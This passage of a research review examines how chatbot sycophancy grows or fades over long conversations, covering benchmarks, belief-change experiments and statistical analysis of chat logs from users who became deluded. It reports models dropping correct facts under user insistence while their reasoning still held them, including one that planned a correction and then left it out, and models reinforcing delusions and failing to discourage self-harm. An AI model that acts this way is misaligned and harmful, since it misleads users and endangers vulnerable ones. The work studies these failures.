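A chatbot may change its answer without changing its assessment of the facts. Four of the models in SPINE write out reasoning that researchers can read. On false premises, the reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83% of collapses by DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 65% by the small open model Olmo 3 7B Think, and 50% by Claude Sonnet 5. On stereotypes, the share ranged from 65% to 89%. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning included a statement that agreeing would be a lie and a plan to add a corrective note, but its reply contained no such note.

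This result agrees with *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, which found that models could reason correctly and still give wrong answers over eight turns of pushback. Neither result proves that a model knowingly hides the truth, because a fact can appear in the reasoning without determining the answer. Two of the four models write out reasoning only on some turns, so their figures omit some of their collapses.

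The finding still matters for the theory because, in the averaging and Bayesian models, someone who changes their stated position has taken on new information. In most of these collapses, the chatbot appears instead to be responding to the user's insistence. It might return to the truth as soon as the user stopped insisting, but we can't tell from SPINE, which ends each conversation at the first collapse. In SYCON Bench, where conversations continued after a flip, the weaker models often flipped back.

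### When changing position is the right response

A chatbot should change its answer if the user supplies good evidence, so tests that count every change as a failure will overstate sycophancy. The overstatement may be larger in longer conversations, where users have more chances to add relevant facts. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tries to separate changes justified by evidence from sycophantic ones. Each conversation has five turns, with a simulated user who follows a plan but reacts to the chatbot's replies.

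In one of their illustrations, the user is a team lead who believes a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The chatbot should revise its view if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, but not if the user just says "I need you to take my side", which gives it no new reason to agree. A second score covers how the chatbot treats the user, based on whether it acknowledges what they shared, represents it accurately and leaves their decisions to them.

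Pulipaka and colleagues tested how much this distinction matters by applying SYCON Bench's method to 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence. The method recorded a flip in 25 of them, but in 14 of those the chatbot had correctly updated its view and done nothing wrong. In nine of the 30 conversations without a flip, the chatbot was sycophantic in another way. It had accommodated the user all along, so it never had to change sides.

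They also repeated part of the study by Fanous and colleagues that Chandra and colleagues used to estimate π. The original grading model classified 93 of 400 conversations as sycophantic, while a newer one, given the same replies, classified only 40 that way. Of those 40, nine were valid corrections, and in 11 the chatbot had in fact held firm. An estimate of π from such counts may depend as much on the grader as on the chatbot.

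A measure that counts sympathy as sycophancy could also show a rise where none exists, because people who confide more as a chat goes on will naturally receive more sympathy. The researchers wrote 50 pairs of replies that shared a warm opening and the same reasoning. One reply in each pair reached the conclusion the evidence supported, and the other sided with the user regardless. The emotional validation measure in ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark, flagged all of the sound replies, while the FIGS judge flagged none. Both flagged 96% of the flattering ones.

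Even by this more careful definition, sycophancy was common. Of the eight models, Grok 4.6 had the lowest failure rate, at 26%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, at 64%. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27% of conversations and Claude Fable 5.1 in 49%. None failed by refusing to update when the evidence called for it. An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate to 7%, but the rate at which it failed to treat the user with appropriate understanding rose from 5.5% to 42%.

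For each failure, the judge quoted the sentence that showed it most clearly. Only 6% of those sentences were in the first reply. The share rose with every reply, to 31% in the fifth, and later failures were more often severe. A single-turn test would have missed nearly all of these failures. But the clearest sentence may not be the first sign of a failure, and the plans make the user press harder as the conversation goes on. A chatbot that was equally susceptible to pressure throughout would show the same pattern.

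### Long histories without an argument

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of ordinary use, in which most people aren't deliberately pressing the chatbot to give way. For two weeks, 38 students from 11 US colleges used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, from coursework to recipes. Each student kept to one continuous conversation and sent an average of 90 messages.

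The researchers then gave five models requests for advice based on ten Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no history, with a student's full conversation as context, or with a short profile of the student that a model had extracted from that conversation.

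| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change with full conversation | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the five models, a short user profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. This is evidence against the idea that length itself makes chatbots sycophantic. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a user profile increased inappropriate agreement, though by a smaller amount. Many chatbots now build such profiles automatically,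 so the effect may appear in the first reply of a new chat.

Length alone did make some models more sycophantic. When the history was unrelated text of the same length, Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic, more than half of its increase with real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose by 9 points. Llama's figures are less reliable than the others because it often produced gibberish after long histories, and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations for that model.

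Jain and colleagues compared replies with and without two weeks of history, so their results don't show whether sycophancy rose steadily, jumped early or levelled off. In the averaging model, their results mean s can depend on the history and on how the product stores it. A constant s would be roughly right for GPT-5.1 but badly wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a profile.

### Simulated users who become deluded

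Some researchers have built simulated users who resemble the people in the 2025 reports. These users bring a strange idea and develop it with the chatbot's help, so the danger is more that the chatbot encourages them than that it gives way. In Spiral-Bench, by the independent developer Sam Paech, one language model plays such a user for 20 turns, and another grades each of the chatbot's replies for behaviours such as praising the user, pushing back and reinforcing delusions.

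Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, adapted it to test ChatGPT as people actually use it. Research assistants copied a simulated user's messages into the ChatGPT website and graded the replies by hand. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half on the website and half through the API, the connection software developers use. The topics included vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and pseudoscientific theories.

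On the website, the older GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The two models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. An average over the whole conversation would have hidden this difference, which is important because help matters most once the user is in serious trouble.

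In the same conversations, GPT-4o also behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website. In GPT-5's API results, harmful behaviours were about ten times as common as helpful ones in August 2025, but by October the helpful ones were far more common. Most benchmarks, including SPINE, use the API, so their collapse rates may not match what app users experience.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages to 15 models, one for each day of a simulated month. The messages describe a stressed, isolated man who gradually becomes psychotic and comes to suspect the technology around him. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated his experiences as a possible mental health problem.

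The models differed greatly. Claude Haiku 4.5 first raised the possibility on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. Claude Opus 4.1 changed abruptly on day 21, while Claude Opus 3 kept going back and forth. Recognising the problem didn't always lead to protective advice. Neither GPT-5.1 model ever suggested that the man take a break from talking to it.

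Eleven of the 15 models became more cautious as the conversation grew longer, the opposite of the pattern in SPINE. But the man's symptoms also became more obvious each day, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of clearer warning signs. In SPINE, the false claim stayed the same while the pressure continued. Chatbots may therefore become more agreeable over time when a claim stays fixed but less agreeable when it escalates.

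This study had only one conversation per model, and chance can affect the results a great deal. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran the same scenarios three times with the same model, only about 50 to 60% of the sycophancy scenarios got the same verdict every time. The exact days are therefore uncertain, though a difference as large as day 3 versus never is less likely to be due to chance.

*DelusionEval* (2026) uses real conversations instead of a simulated user. Moore, Mock and colleagues took 589 stretches of chat from 18 people who reported psychological harm and had newer models write a new reply to each of the user's messages, varying how much of the earlier conversation the models could see. Seeing 100 more messages made models about 4 percentage points more likely to encourage delusions, even after accounting for how often the chatbot had done so earlier in the conversation. When users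 expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41% with 350 more messages.

The extra 100 messages had no clear effect on sycophancy, which in this study mostly means flattery and claims that the user's ideas are very important. Longer histories can therefore make a chatbot more dangerous to a deluded user without making it more flattering, and a developer who tracked only flattery would miss the change.

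### What simulated users cannot show

In the formal models, agreement compounds because the user grows more convinced, which draws more agreement from the chatbot. But SPINE's simulated user is just as certain on turn 25 as on turn 2, and the man in Sterna and colleagues' script deteriorates in the same way whatever the chatbot tells him. In both designs, the chatbot's replies have no effect on the user. The studies can show how a chatbot responds to a given kind of user, but the rise and fall of its collapse rate doesn't measure r, the share of a push on the user's belief that remains after each turn.

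The user in Kirgis and colleagues' test does react to the chatbot's replies, but a language model is simulating how a person would respond, and the result can be unrealistic. In one conversation, the user agreed to call a crisis line, reported riding in an ambulance and then arriving at the hospital, and kept chatting throughout. *AI Psychosis* (2026) builds its simulated users from Reddit posts, so their messages have more of the style and concerns of real people. But those posts don't show how much a chatbot's agreement would have changed the person's mind.

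Simulated users also never leave the conversation. Jain and colleagues note that the average conversation in WildChat, the collection of real chats that Qiu and colleagues analysed, lasts only 2.5 turns. Someone who hears the same correction five times may give up, change the subject or try a different chatbot. People who continue for hundreds of turns are unusual, and may do so because the chatbot agrees with them. A collapse rate at turn 25 applies only if everyone persists that long, so we can't multiply it by the number of chatbot users to estimate how many receive a false answer.

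The tests also don't reproduce everything that surrounds a real conversation. When Moore and colleagues had GPT-4o answer messages from real chats again, 36% of its replies were sycophantic, compared with 62% of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. The researchers had deliberately selected harmful stretches of conversation, which explains part of the gap. They suggest that the original product's hidden instructions and its memory of earlier chats may explain some of the rest.

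Simulated users are better suited to measuring the chatbot's half of the loop. A researcher could repeat the single-turn test for loop gain at turns 1, 10 and 25 of otherwise identical conversations, varying only how strongly the user leans toward a view. Comparing the results across turns would show whether the gain grows with length. SPINE comes closest to this design, but its user is always fully convinced.

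## How far do people's own beliefs move?

In short conversations, people's beliefs usually move only a little. Ordinary chatbots are sycophantic, but there is little experimental evidence that they make people more extreme than having no chat. In the broadest experiment, they made people's choices less extreme. Chatbots that researchers have made more agreeable do push people towards the views they already hold, at least compared with ordinary or critical chatbots. Whether these effects compound is unknown, because hardly any experiment has run long enough to test it.

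### Decisions after a three-minute chat

John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested an unusually wide range of decisions in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave each of 1,510 US adults ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending little or a substantial amount. For each task, they were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The average chat lasted three minutes, or four to five turns.

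Without a chat, people who leaned towards a higher choice chose, on average, 1.03 standard deviations higher than people who leaned towards a lower one. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's choices in a task vary.) After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, this gap was about a fifth (0.22 standard deviations) smaller, and both sides had moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the change was at least marginally significant in ten. The only widening that reached that level of significance was in a task that asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee.

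Conlon and Schwardmann found that the chatbot brought people's choices closer together, although sycophancy worked against this. They asked 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result, assuming that the chatbot was sycophantic. Of these, 82% expected it to push choices apart, and 10% expected it to bring them together by at least as much as it did. Only six predicted both the convergence and the opposing effect of sycophancy.

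The likely explanation is that the chatbot also told people things they hadn't considered. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat. Someone who leans one way has probably overlooked some points on the other side, so those points may affect them more than another argument for what they already think. The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's leaning, but 38% of the arguments it raised went against that leaning.

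In the more sycophantic version, only 23% did. People who used it ended up about as far apart as people who had no chat. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, however, the extra sycophancy left the two sides 0.18 standard deviations further apart. Assuming the effect is linear, the author calculates that a chatbot would leave the gap unchanged if about 80% of its arguments supported the user, and would widen it if more did.

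The ordinary chatbot's effect didn't clearly grow or shrink over the ten tasks, which took about an hour in total. But each task was about something new, so this result doesn't show what happens when a chatbot keeps agreeing with the same belief.

### Personal conflicts and political views

Cheng and colleagues found harm in a more personal situation. Their 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, people who had used the sycophantic version rated their behaviour 1.03 points closer to "right" on a seven-point scale than those who had used the other version (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were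 also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

In a companion experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply from an AI. The difference in how right they felt was 2.07 points, twice as large as after the eight-turn chat. People may hold firmer views about their own past conflicts than about imagined ones. Either way, how far people's beliefs move depends on more than the number of turns.

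*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports effects on political attitudes from three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Participants in these experiments saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. In the first, as Hedrih describes it, 1,083 people rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty before and after a short chat. One group discussed gun control with ordinary GPT-4o, another with GPT-4o instructed to validate their views, and a third with GPT-4o instructed to question them. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and healthcare.

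In these experiments, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. But Conlon and Schwardmann's summary points out that both versions shifted attitudes only sometimes, and that ordinary chatbots had no effect on them. In their own work, Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that extra sycophancy matters, but that the amount in ordinary chatbots doesn't make people more extreme on average.

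### Compared with what?

These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they compare sycophantic chatbots with different things. Cheng and colleagues compared theirs with a chatbot that took the opposite side. They asked people how right they felt after the chat but not before it, so the 1.03-point difference could mean that the sycophantic chatbot made people feel more justified, that the opposing one made them feel less so, or both. The experiment shows that a chatbot's judgement affects how right people feel, but not whether they would have been better off without a chatbot.

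Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and colleagues compared sycophantic chatbots with a neutral one throughout *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Since a chatbot without special instructions already tends to agree, they used a second step to remove any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios. After a single conversation, those with the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those with the neutral one. These outcomes differ from those Cheng and colleagues measured, but they are similar enough to suggest that the critical chatbot produced part of the difference in that earlier study.

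Whether a sycophantic chatbot looks harmful can depend on what it is compared with. In a three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with a sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than people with one that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than people with a neutral one. Conlon and Schwardmann's results also depend on the comparison.

| Experiment | Chatbot | Compared with | Difference |
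|---|---|---|---|
| 30 decision tasks | Ordinary | No chat | Choices 0.22 SD closer together |
| 30 decision tasks | Extra sycophantic | No chat | None clear |
| 30 decision tasks | Extra sycophantic | Ordinary chatbot | Choices 0.18 SD further apart |
| Three weeks of advice | Sycophantic | Neutral chatbot | None clear in certainty |
| Three weeks of advice | Sycophantic | Challenging chatbot | More certain |
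| A real conflict | Sycophantic | Chatbot that takes the other side | Feel 1.03 points more in the right |

(SD stands for standard deviation.)

People deciding whether to consult a chatbot at all need the comparison with no chat. Developers deciding how agreeable to make a chatbot need the comparison with a less sycophantic version, as do researchers estimating the per-turn bias.

### Choices, attitudes and confidence

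People can also become surer of a decision without making a more extreme one, as happened in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, participants were 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain that their choice was the best one for them, although their choices had moved towards the middle. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further but reduced errors by less. A researcher who measured only choices would have concluded that the more sycophantic chatbot had no effect.

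Greater certainty can be justified, since good information should make people surer. But here the chatbot that raised certainty more improved accuracy less, though the difference in accuracy was not significant in every analysis.

Counting how many people change their minds has a similar weakness, because the count may leave out people who become more convinced of their original view. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 83 people in which 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that opposed them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that reinforced their view. By this measure, the reinforcing chatbot could look as harmless as the balanced one even if it had strengthened people's existing views.

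In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, too, the accuracy-first chatbot affected people's confidence but had no clear effect on how often they changed their opinions. Each of the 200 participants talked to one of four versions of the chatbot for at most seven turns per topic. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on opinions.

A sycophantic chatbot may also do harm by failing to correct people, as in the averaging model. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, the less sycophantic of the two chatbots turned more of the novices' wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones.

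How much a chatbot can correct a user may depend on the subject of the conversation. In an investment task, it can bring in facts that the user lacks. In a private quarrel, it has only the user's account, so it can do little to challenge that account beyond asking questions and suggesting the other person's likely point of view. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's perspective. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between subjective and objective ones, but none of their tasks concerned a quarrel in the participant's own life.

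### Agreeable manner and agreement in substance

A chatbot can flatter someone while arguing against them, or argue for their view without flattering them. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate flattery from argument in spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, or 16 turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough with one group and that it had gone too far with another, and assigned it no position with a third. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a chatbot.

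People moved towards the position the chatbot argued for. Compared with the control group, those who heard that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points in that direction, and those who heard the opposite case moved 0.38 points the other way. The chatbot with no assigned position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Indiscriminate flattery would instead push people on each side further towards their own end of the scale.

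For comparison, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested chatbots trying to persuade UK adults on political issues, in conversations averaging seven turns and nine minutes. GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points, or 41%, more persuasive in conversation than in a static message. This implies that the conversation moved people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, which is close to the largest effect in the voice experiment.

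Frantzi and colleagues also had another AI model judge whether each conversation was sycophantic. It classified 98% of the conversations without an assigned position as sycophantic, and 87% of those with one. Sycophantic conversations made people feel that the chatbot was more aligned with them and more persuasive, but their final opinions did not differ significantly on average (−0.05 points, p = 0.84).

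That average is a poor measure of sycophancy's effect, since pushes in opposite directions would cancel out. A better measure is the gap between people on the two sides, which sycophantic conversations did not widen. If anything, they narrowed it, though the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The author calculates from the regression results that two people who began one point apart ended 1.02 points apart in the control group and 0.90 points apart after talking to the chatbot with no assigned position. The final gap was about an eighth smaller than in the control group. Conlon and Schwardmann also found a reduction, of a fifth.

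These results call for caution because only about 40 of the 452 conversations counted as non-sycophantic, and the researchers didn't assign people to them at random. The "sycophantic" label also covered both outright agreement and disagreement too soft to challenge the user, so it didn't fully separate what the chatbot said from how it said it.

The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues is stronger evidence because it assigned facts and validation at random. Some sycophantic chatbots gave facts on the user's side, and others validated the user without any facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for most of their enjoyment. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the share of supportive arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. There is therefore some experimental support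 for the danger that a factual sycophant poses in the formal models. Removing only a chatbot's compliments would probably leave most of its effect on beliefs.

### A chatbot that begins as an opponent

In the debate experiment by Jiang and colleagues, which began with 266 people, the chatbot shifted toward the other side's position much more than the participants did. Participants changed their views slightly more than people who only read a statement, but the difference was not statistically significant, whether or not the chatbot knew personal details about the participants.

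The experiment was too small to measure the effect of conversation precisely, so it doesn't show that there is none. For the standard chatbot, the difference was 0.12 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.46. That is 3% of the scale's range, about the same fraction as the 2.94-point advantage of conversation over a static message in the persuasion experiment, though the measures differ because Jiang and colleagues counted changes in either direction. The control group could also search the web, which may have changed some people's beliefs.

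The experiment also tracked changes in both sides' stances during the conversation, using a language model to compare each message with the speaker's previous one. Changes became rarer as the debate went on. For participants, the chance of a change fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn, and after turn 20 both sides mostly kept the same stance. Many people shifted during the debate and then returned to their original view.

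This is evidence against compounding in a debate, because compounding would make shifts larger or more frequent. But the labels didn't record how large each shift was, and the chatbot began by disagreeing. When a chatbot agrees from the start, there are no opposing arguments to run out, so the user's belief could change differently.

Participants also underestimated how far the chatbot had moved toward their view. On average, the distance between the participant's position and the standard chatbot's shrank by 44% of the scale. When asked how similar the two positions were at the start and the end, participants reported a change of only 29% of the scale. Someone who doesn't notice that a chatbot has moved toward their view could easily mistake its agreement for independent evidence, as the users in the Bayesian models do.

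### Experiments that last for weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues describe their three-week experiment as the first to follow the effects of sycophantic AI over time. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group with no AI. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each, or 84 to 240 turns in total if they completed them all. The topics involved doing something possibly unwise, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so a sycophantic chatbot could do harm.

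Participants rated how certain they were of their perspective after every session. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, but it should have risen if repeated agreement made people steadily more confident in their own judgement. The sycophantic chatbot also did not lead people to rate themselves further above the average person than the neutral one did, although Rathje and colleagues had found this effect after brief chats.

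Still, the experiment did not test whether a single belief compounds. Participants chose a topic for each session, so consecutive ratings could be about different topics. The chatbot also kept no memory of earlier sessions, so it could respond to a belief that had grown stronger since the previous week only if the user expressed it again. The people in the 2025 reports, by contrast, returned to one idea for weeks, often within the same chat.

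People's feelings about the chatbot and about other people did change. Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than in the neutral group. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), but they didn't spend less time with others.

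These changes could affect beliefs indirectly. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left participants feeling more strongly that they had already talked their problem through enough. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. If such feelings led someone to stop discussing an idea with other people, they would lose a source of correction. In the earlier models, less of each push would then fade between turns, and r would rise. The study didn't test whether this happens.

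Other experiments lasting weeks have focused on wellbeing and relationships. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had participants talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and tested whether they would choose an AI or a human for support. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily use of Replika, a companion chatbot, with daily word games, using surveys of outcomes such as loneliness, self-esteem and the desire for social contact. These outcomes don't show how the strength of a particular belief changes from one conversation to the next.

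The effects of one conversation may fade. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), one conversation with an AI that contradicted what people expected of political opponents reduced polarisation, but the effect was gone by a follow-up survey more than two weeks later. The researchers suggest that lasting change may take repeated conversations. A push towards what someone already believes might last longer, because their friends and usual news sources may reinforce it.

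### How long would an experiment need to be?

Conlon and Schwardmann's results give a rough idea of the size of the push. Their more sycophantic chatbot left the two sides 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one, so it moved each side by about 0.09. Spread evenly over four or five turns, this is about 0.02 standard deviations per turn. (This and the following calculations are the author's own.)

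The long-run effect of such a push depends on r, as in the earlier examples. If a tenth of the total faded each turn, the person would never move more than 0.2 standard deviations. If the pushes simply added up, they would move a full standard deviation after about 50 turns. If the total also grew by 5% per turn, that would take about 26 turns. All three are consistent with what Conlon and Schwardmann observed, because their chats ended so early.

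The table shows how far a person would have moved at different points if the pushes added up or if they compounded. The last column shows how many people a researcher would need in each of two groups, one for each pattern, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Turns | Pushes add | Total also grows 5% a turn | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
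| 5 | 0.10 SD | 0.11 SD | about 140,000 |
| 8 | 0.16 SD | 0.19 SD | about 16,000 |
| 16 | 0.32 SD | 0.47 SD | about 670 |
| 30 | 0.60 SD | 1.33 SD | about 30 |

Longer conversations help detect compounding far more than larger samples do. The eight-turn experiment by Cheng and colleagues, with about 400 people per group, was far too small to detect this amount. The voice experiment, with 16 turns and roughly 150 people in each chatbot group, was closer but still too small.

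Measuring a person's belief only at the end of a long conversation can't show whether the chatbot's influence grew or was larger all along. Researchers need to measure the belief at several points, and few have. In the number-sequence experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths asked people for their confidence three times, but within about five minutes. Jiang and colleagues tracked stances turn by turn, but with a chatbot that began as an opponent. Ibrahim and colleagues measured certainty 12 times, but the topics changed. None of these experiments followed one belief through a long conversation with a chatbot that agreed from the start.

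Asking people the same question repeatedly might make them stick to their first answer. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning people to stop after 5, 15 or 30 turns and asking each person for their final belief only once.

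## What do the chat logs of people who became deluded show?

In the chat logs of people who became deluded, the user and the chatbot were each more likely to endorse a delusion shortly after the other had, which is what a feedback loop would produce. But the chatbots' own earlier messages did more to keep them endorsing delusions than users' recent messages did. The logs can't show whether the chatbots caused the delusions, because they all come from people who reported harm, and nobody controlled what the chatbots said.

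### The idea of a shared delusion

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Technological folie à deux* that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The chatbot validates a user's suspicion, the user states it more assertively, and the chatbot's next reply builds on that. The researchers call this bidirectional belief amplification. They expect the risk to be higher for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and for isolated people, who have fewer chances to check an idea with someone else.

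To illustrate the idea, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, play both the user and the chatbot. The simulated user, whose paranoia varied between runs, complained that colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch. The chatbot had one of six personalities, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. After ten turns, another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either party predicted a more paranoid one from the other. The coefficient was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user.

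The two positive coefficients form a feedback loop, but paranoia need not keep growing. Their product is 0.17, so a rise in the user's paranoia comes back through the chatbot at about a sixth of its size. The researchers also built part of the result into the simulation by instructing some chatbots to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking, and describe much of their proposal as speculative.

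### Four pathways of influence

Mehta and colleagues looked for such a loop in real conversations. They collected logs from 19 people, most of whom came through the Human Line Project or media contacts. The logs contain 390,447 messages. When the chatbot was known, it was nearly always GPT-4o.

A language model labelled each message as endorsing a delusion if the writer appeared to believe something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes, fiction and hypothetical statements didn't count. By this measure, users endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs.

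The researchers then built a statistical model that predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. It allows for four pathways of influence, since each party can affect the other and also itself. Each pathway has a running total, z, of past endorsements, which fades over time. Whenever the party being influenced writes a message, the model updates the total:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

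For influence from the other party, u is the number of messages endorsing a delusion that the other party has sent since the influenced party last wrote. For self-influence, u is 1 if the party's own previous message endorsed a delusion and 0 if it didn't. The decay rate, λ, determines how much of the total remains after each turn. With λ = 0.86, for example, 42% remains.

The totals then feed into the prediction:

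log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + β × z (other party's messages) + β × z (own messages)

Each pathway has its own β, the strength of its influence. The table gives the estimates for an average participant, and the last two columns are the author's own calculations from them. The first of these two columns shows how much one endorsing message adds to the log-odds of the next message it can affect. The second shows the ceiling, the most a pathway can add if every message endorses the delusion. In that case, z settles at e^(−λ)/(1 − e^(−λ)).

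| Pathway | β | λ | Half-life (turns) | Effect on next message | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.0 |

Users have a strong but brief effect on chatbots. One endorsing message from the user raises the log-odds of endorsement in the chatbot's next reply by 1.25, in the one after that by 0.28, and in the third by 0.06. A chatbot's endorsement affects the user less at first, but the effect lasts longer, and by the third message it is stronger than the user's effect on the chatbot. Self-influence lasts longest, and a chatbot's endorsement still raises the log-odds of endorsement in its own fifth message afterwards by 0.32.

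To test whether the chatbots affected the users, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the pathway from chatbot to user, so that users' delusions could influence the chatbot's replies but not the reverse. The full model fitted the data far better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on three degrees of freedom (the threshold for significance at the 0.1% level is 16.3). So the chatbot's messages help predict what the user will write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

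The statistic is so large partly because the data include about 181,000 user messages. The average improvement per message is small. By the author's calculation, the full model assigned a probability about 0.8% higher on average to what each user actually did, for example 80.7% instead of 80%. For most user messages, the chatbot had endorsed little or nothing recently, so including its replies hardly changed the prediction.

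### Why a chatbot's own messages matter so much

The effect is easier to see when someone has been endorsing a delusion for a while. The next table shows the estimates converted into probabilities for an average participant, again by the author's calculation. Each row assumes a long run of messages in which the parties named always endorsed the delusion and any other party never did.

| Who has been endorsing the delusion | Chatbot's next message endorses it | User's next message endorses it |
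|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7% | 5% |
| Only the user | 28% | 51% |
| Only the chatbot | 81% | 11% |
| Both | 96% | 72% |

When a user endorses a delusion in every message, the chance that a chatbot that has not endorsed it before will do so rises to 28%. If the chatbot has been endorsing the delusion, the chance is 81% even when the user has not. The user's endorsements have a strong effect on the chatbot's replies that fades almost at once, while each of the chatbot's own endorsements continues to make later ones more likely.

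If the pathways are causal, the chatbot's agreement affects users most when they have already been endorsing the delusion. A chatbot that always agrees would raise the chance that such a user's next message endorses the delusion from 51% to 72%. For a user who hasn't been endorsing it, the chance would rise only from 5% to 11%.

The real conversations seldom reached these ceilings. On average, a chatbot's own earlier messages added 1.09 to the log-odds of delusion in its replies, while the user's messages added 0.24. For the user's replies, the chatbot's messages added 0.38 and the user's own added 0.39. The chatbot's influence on the user was about as large as the user's own, despite its much lower ceiling, because chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as users did.

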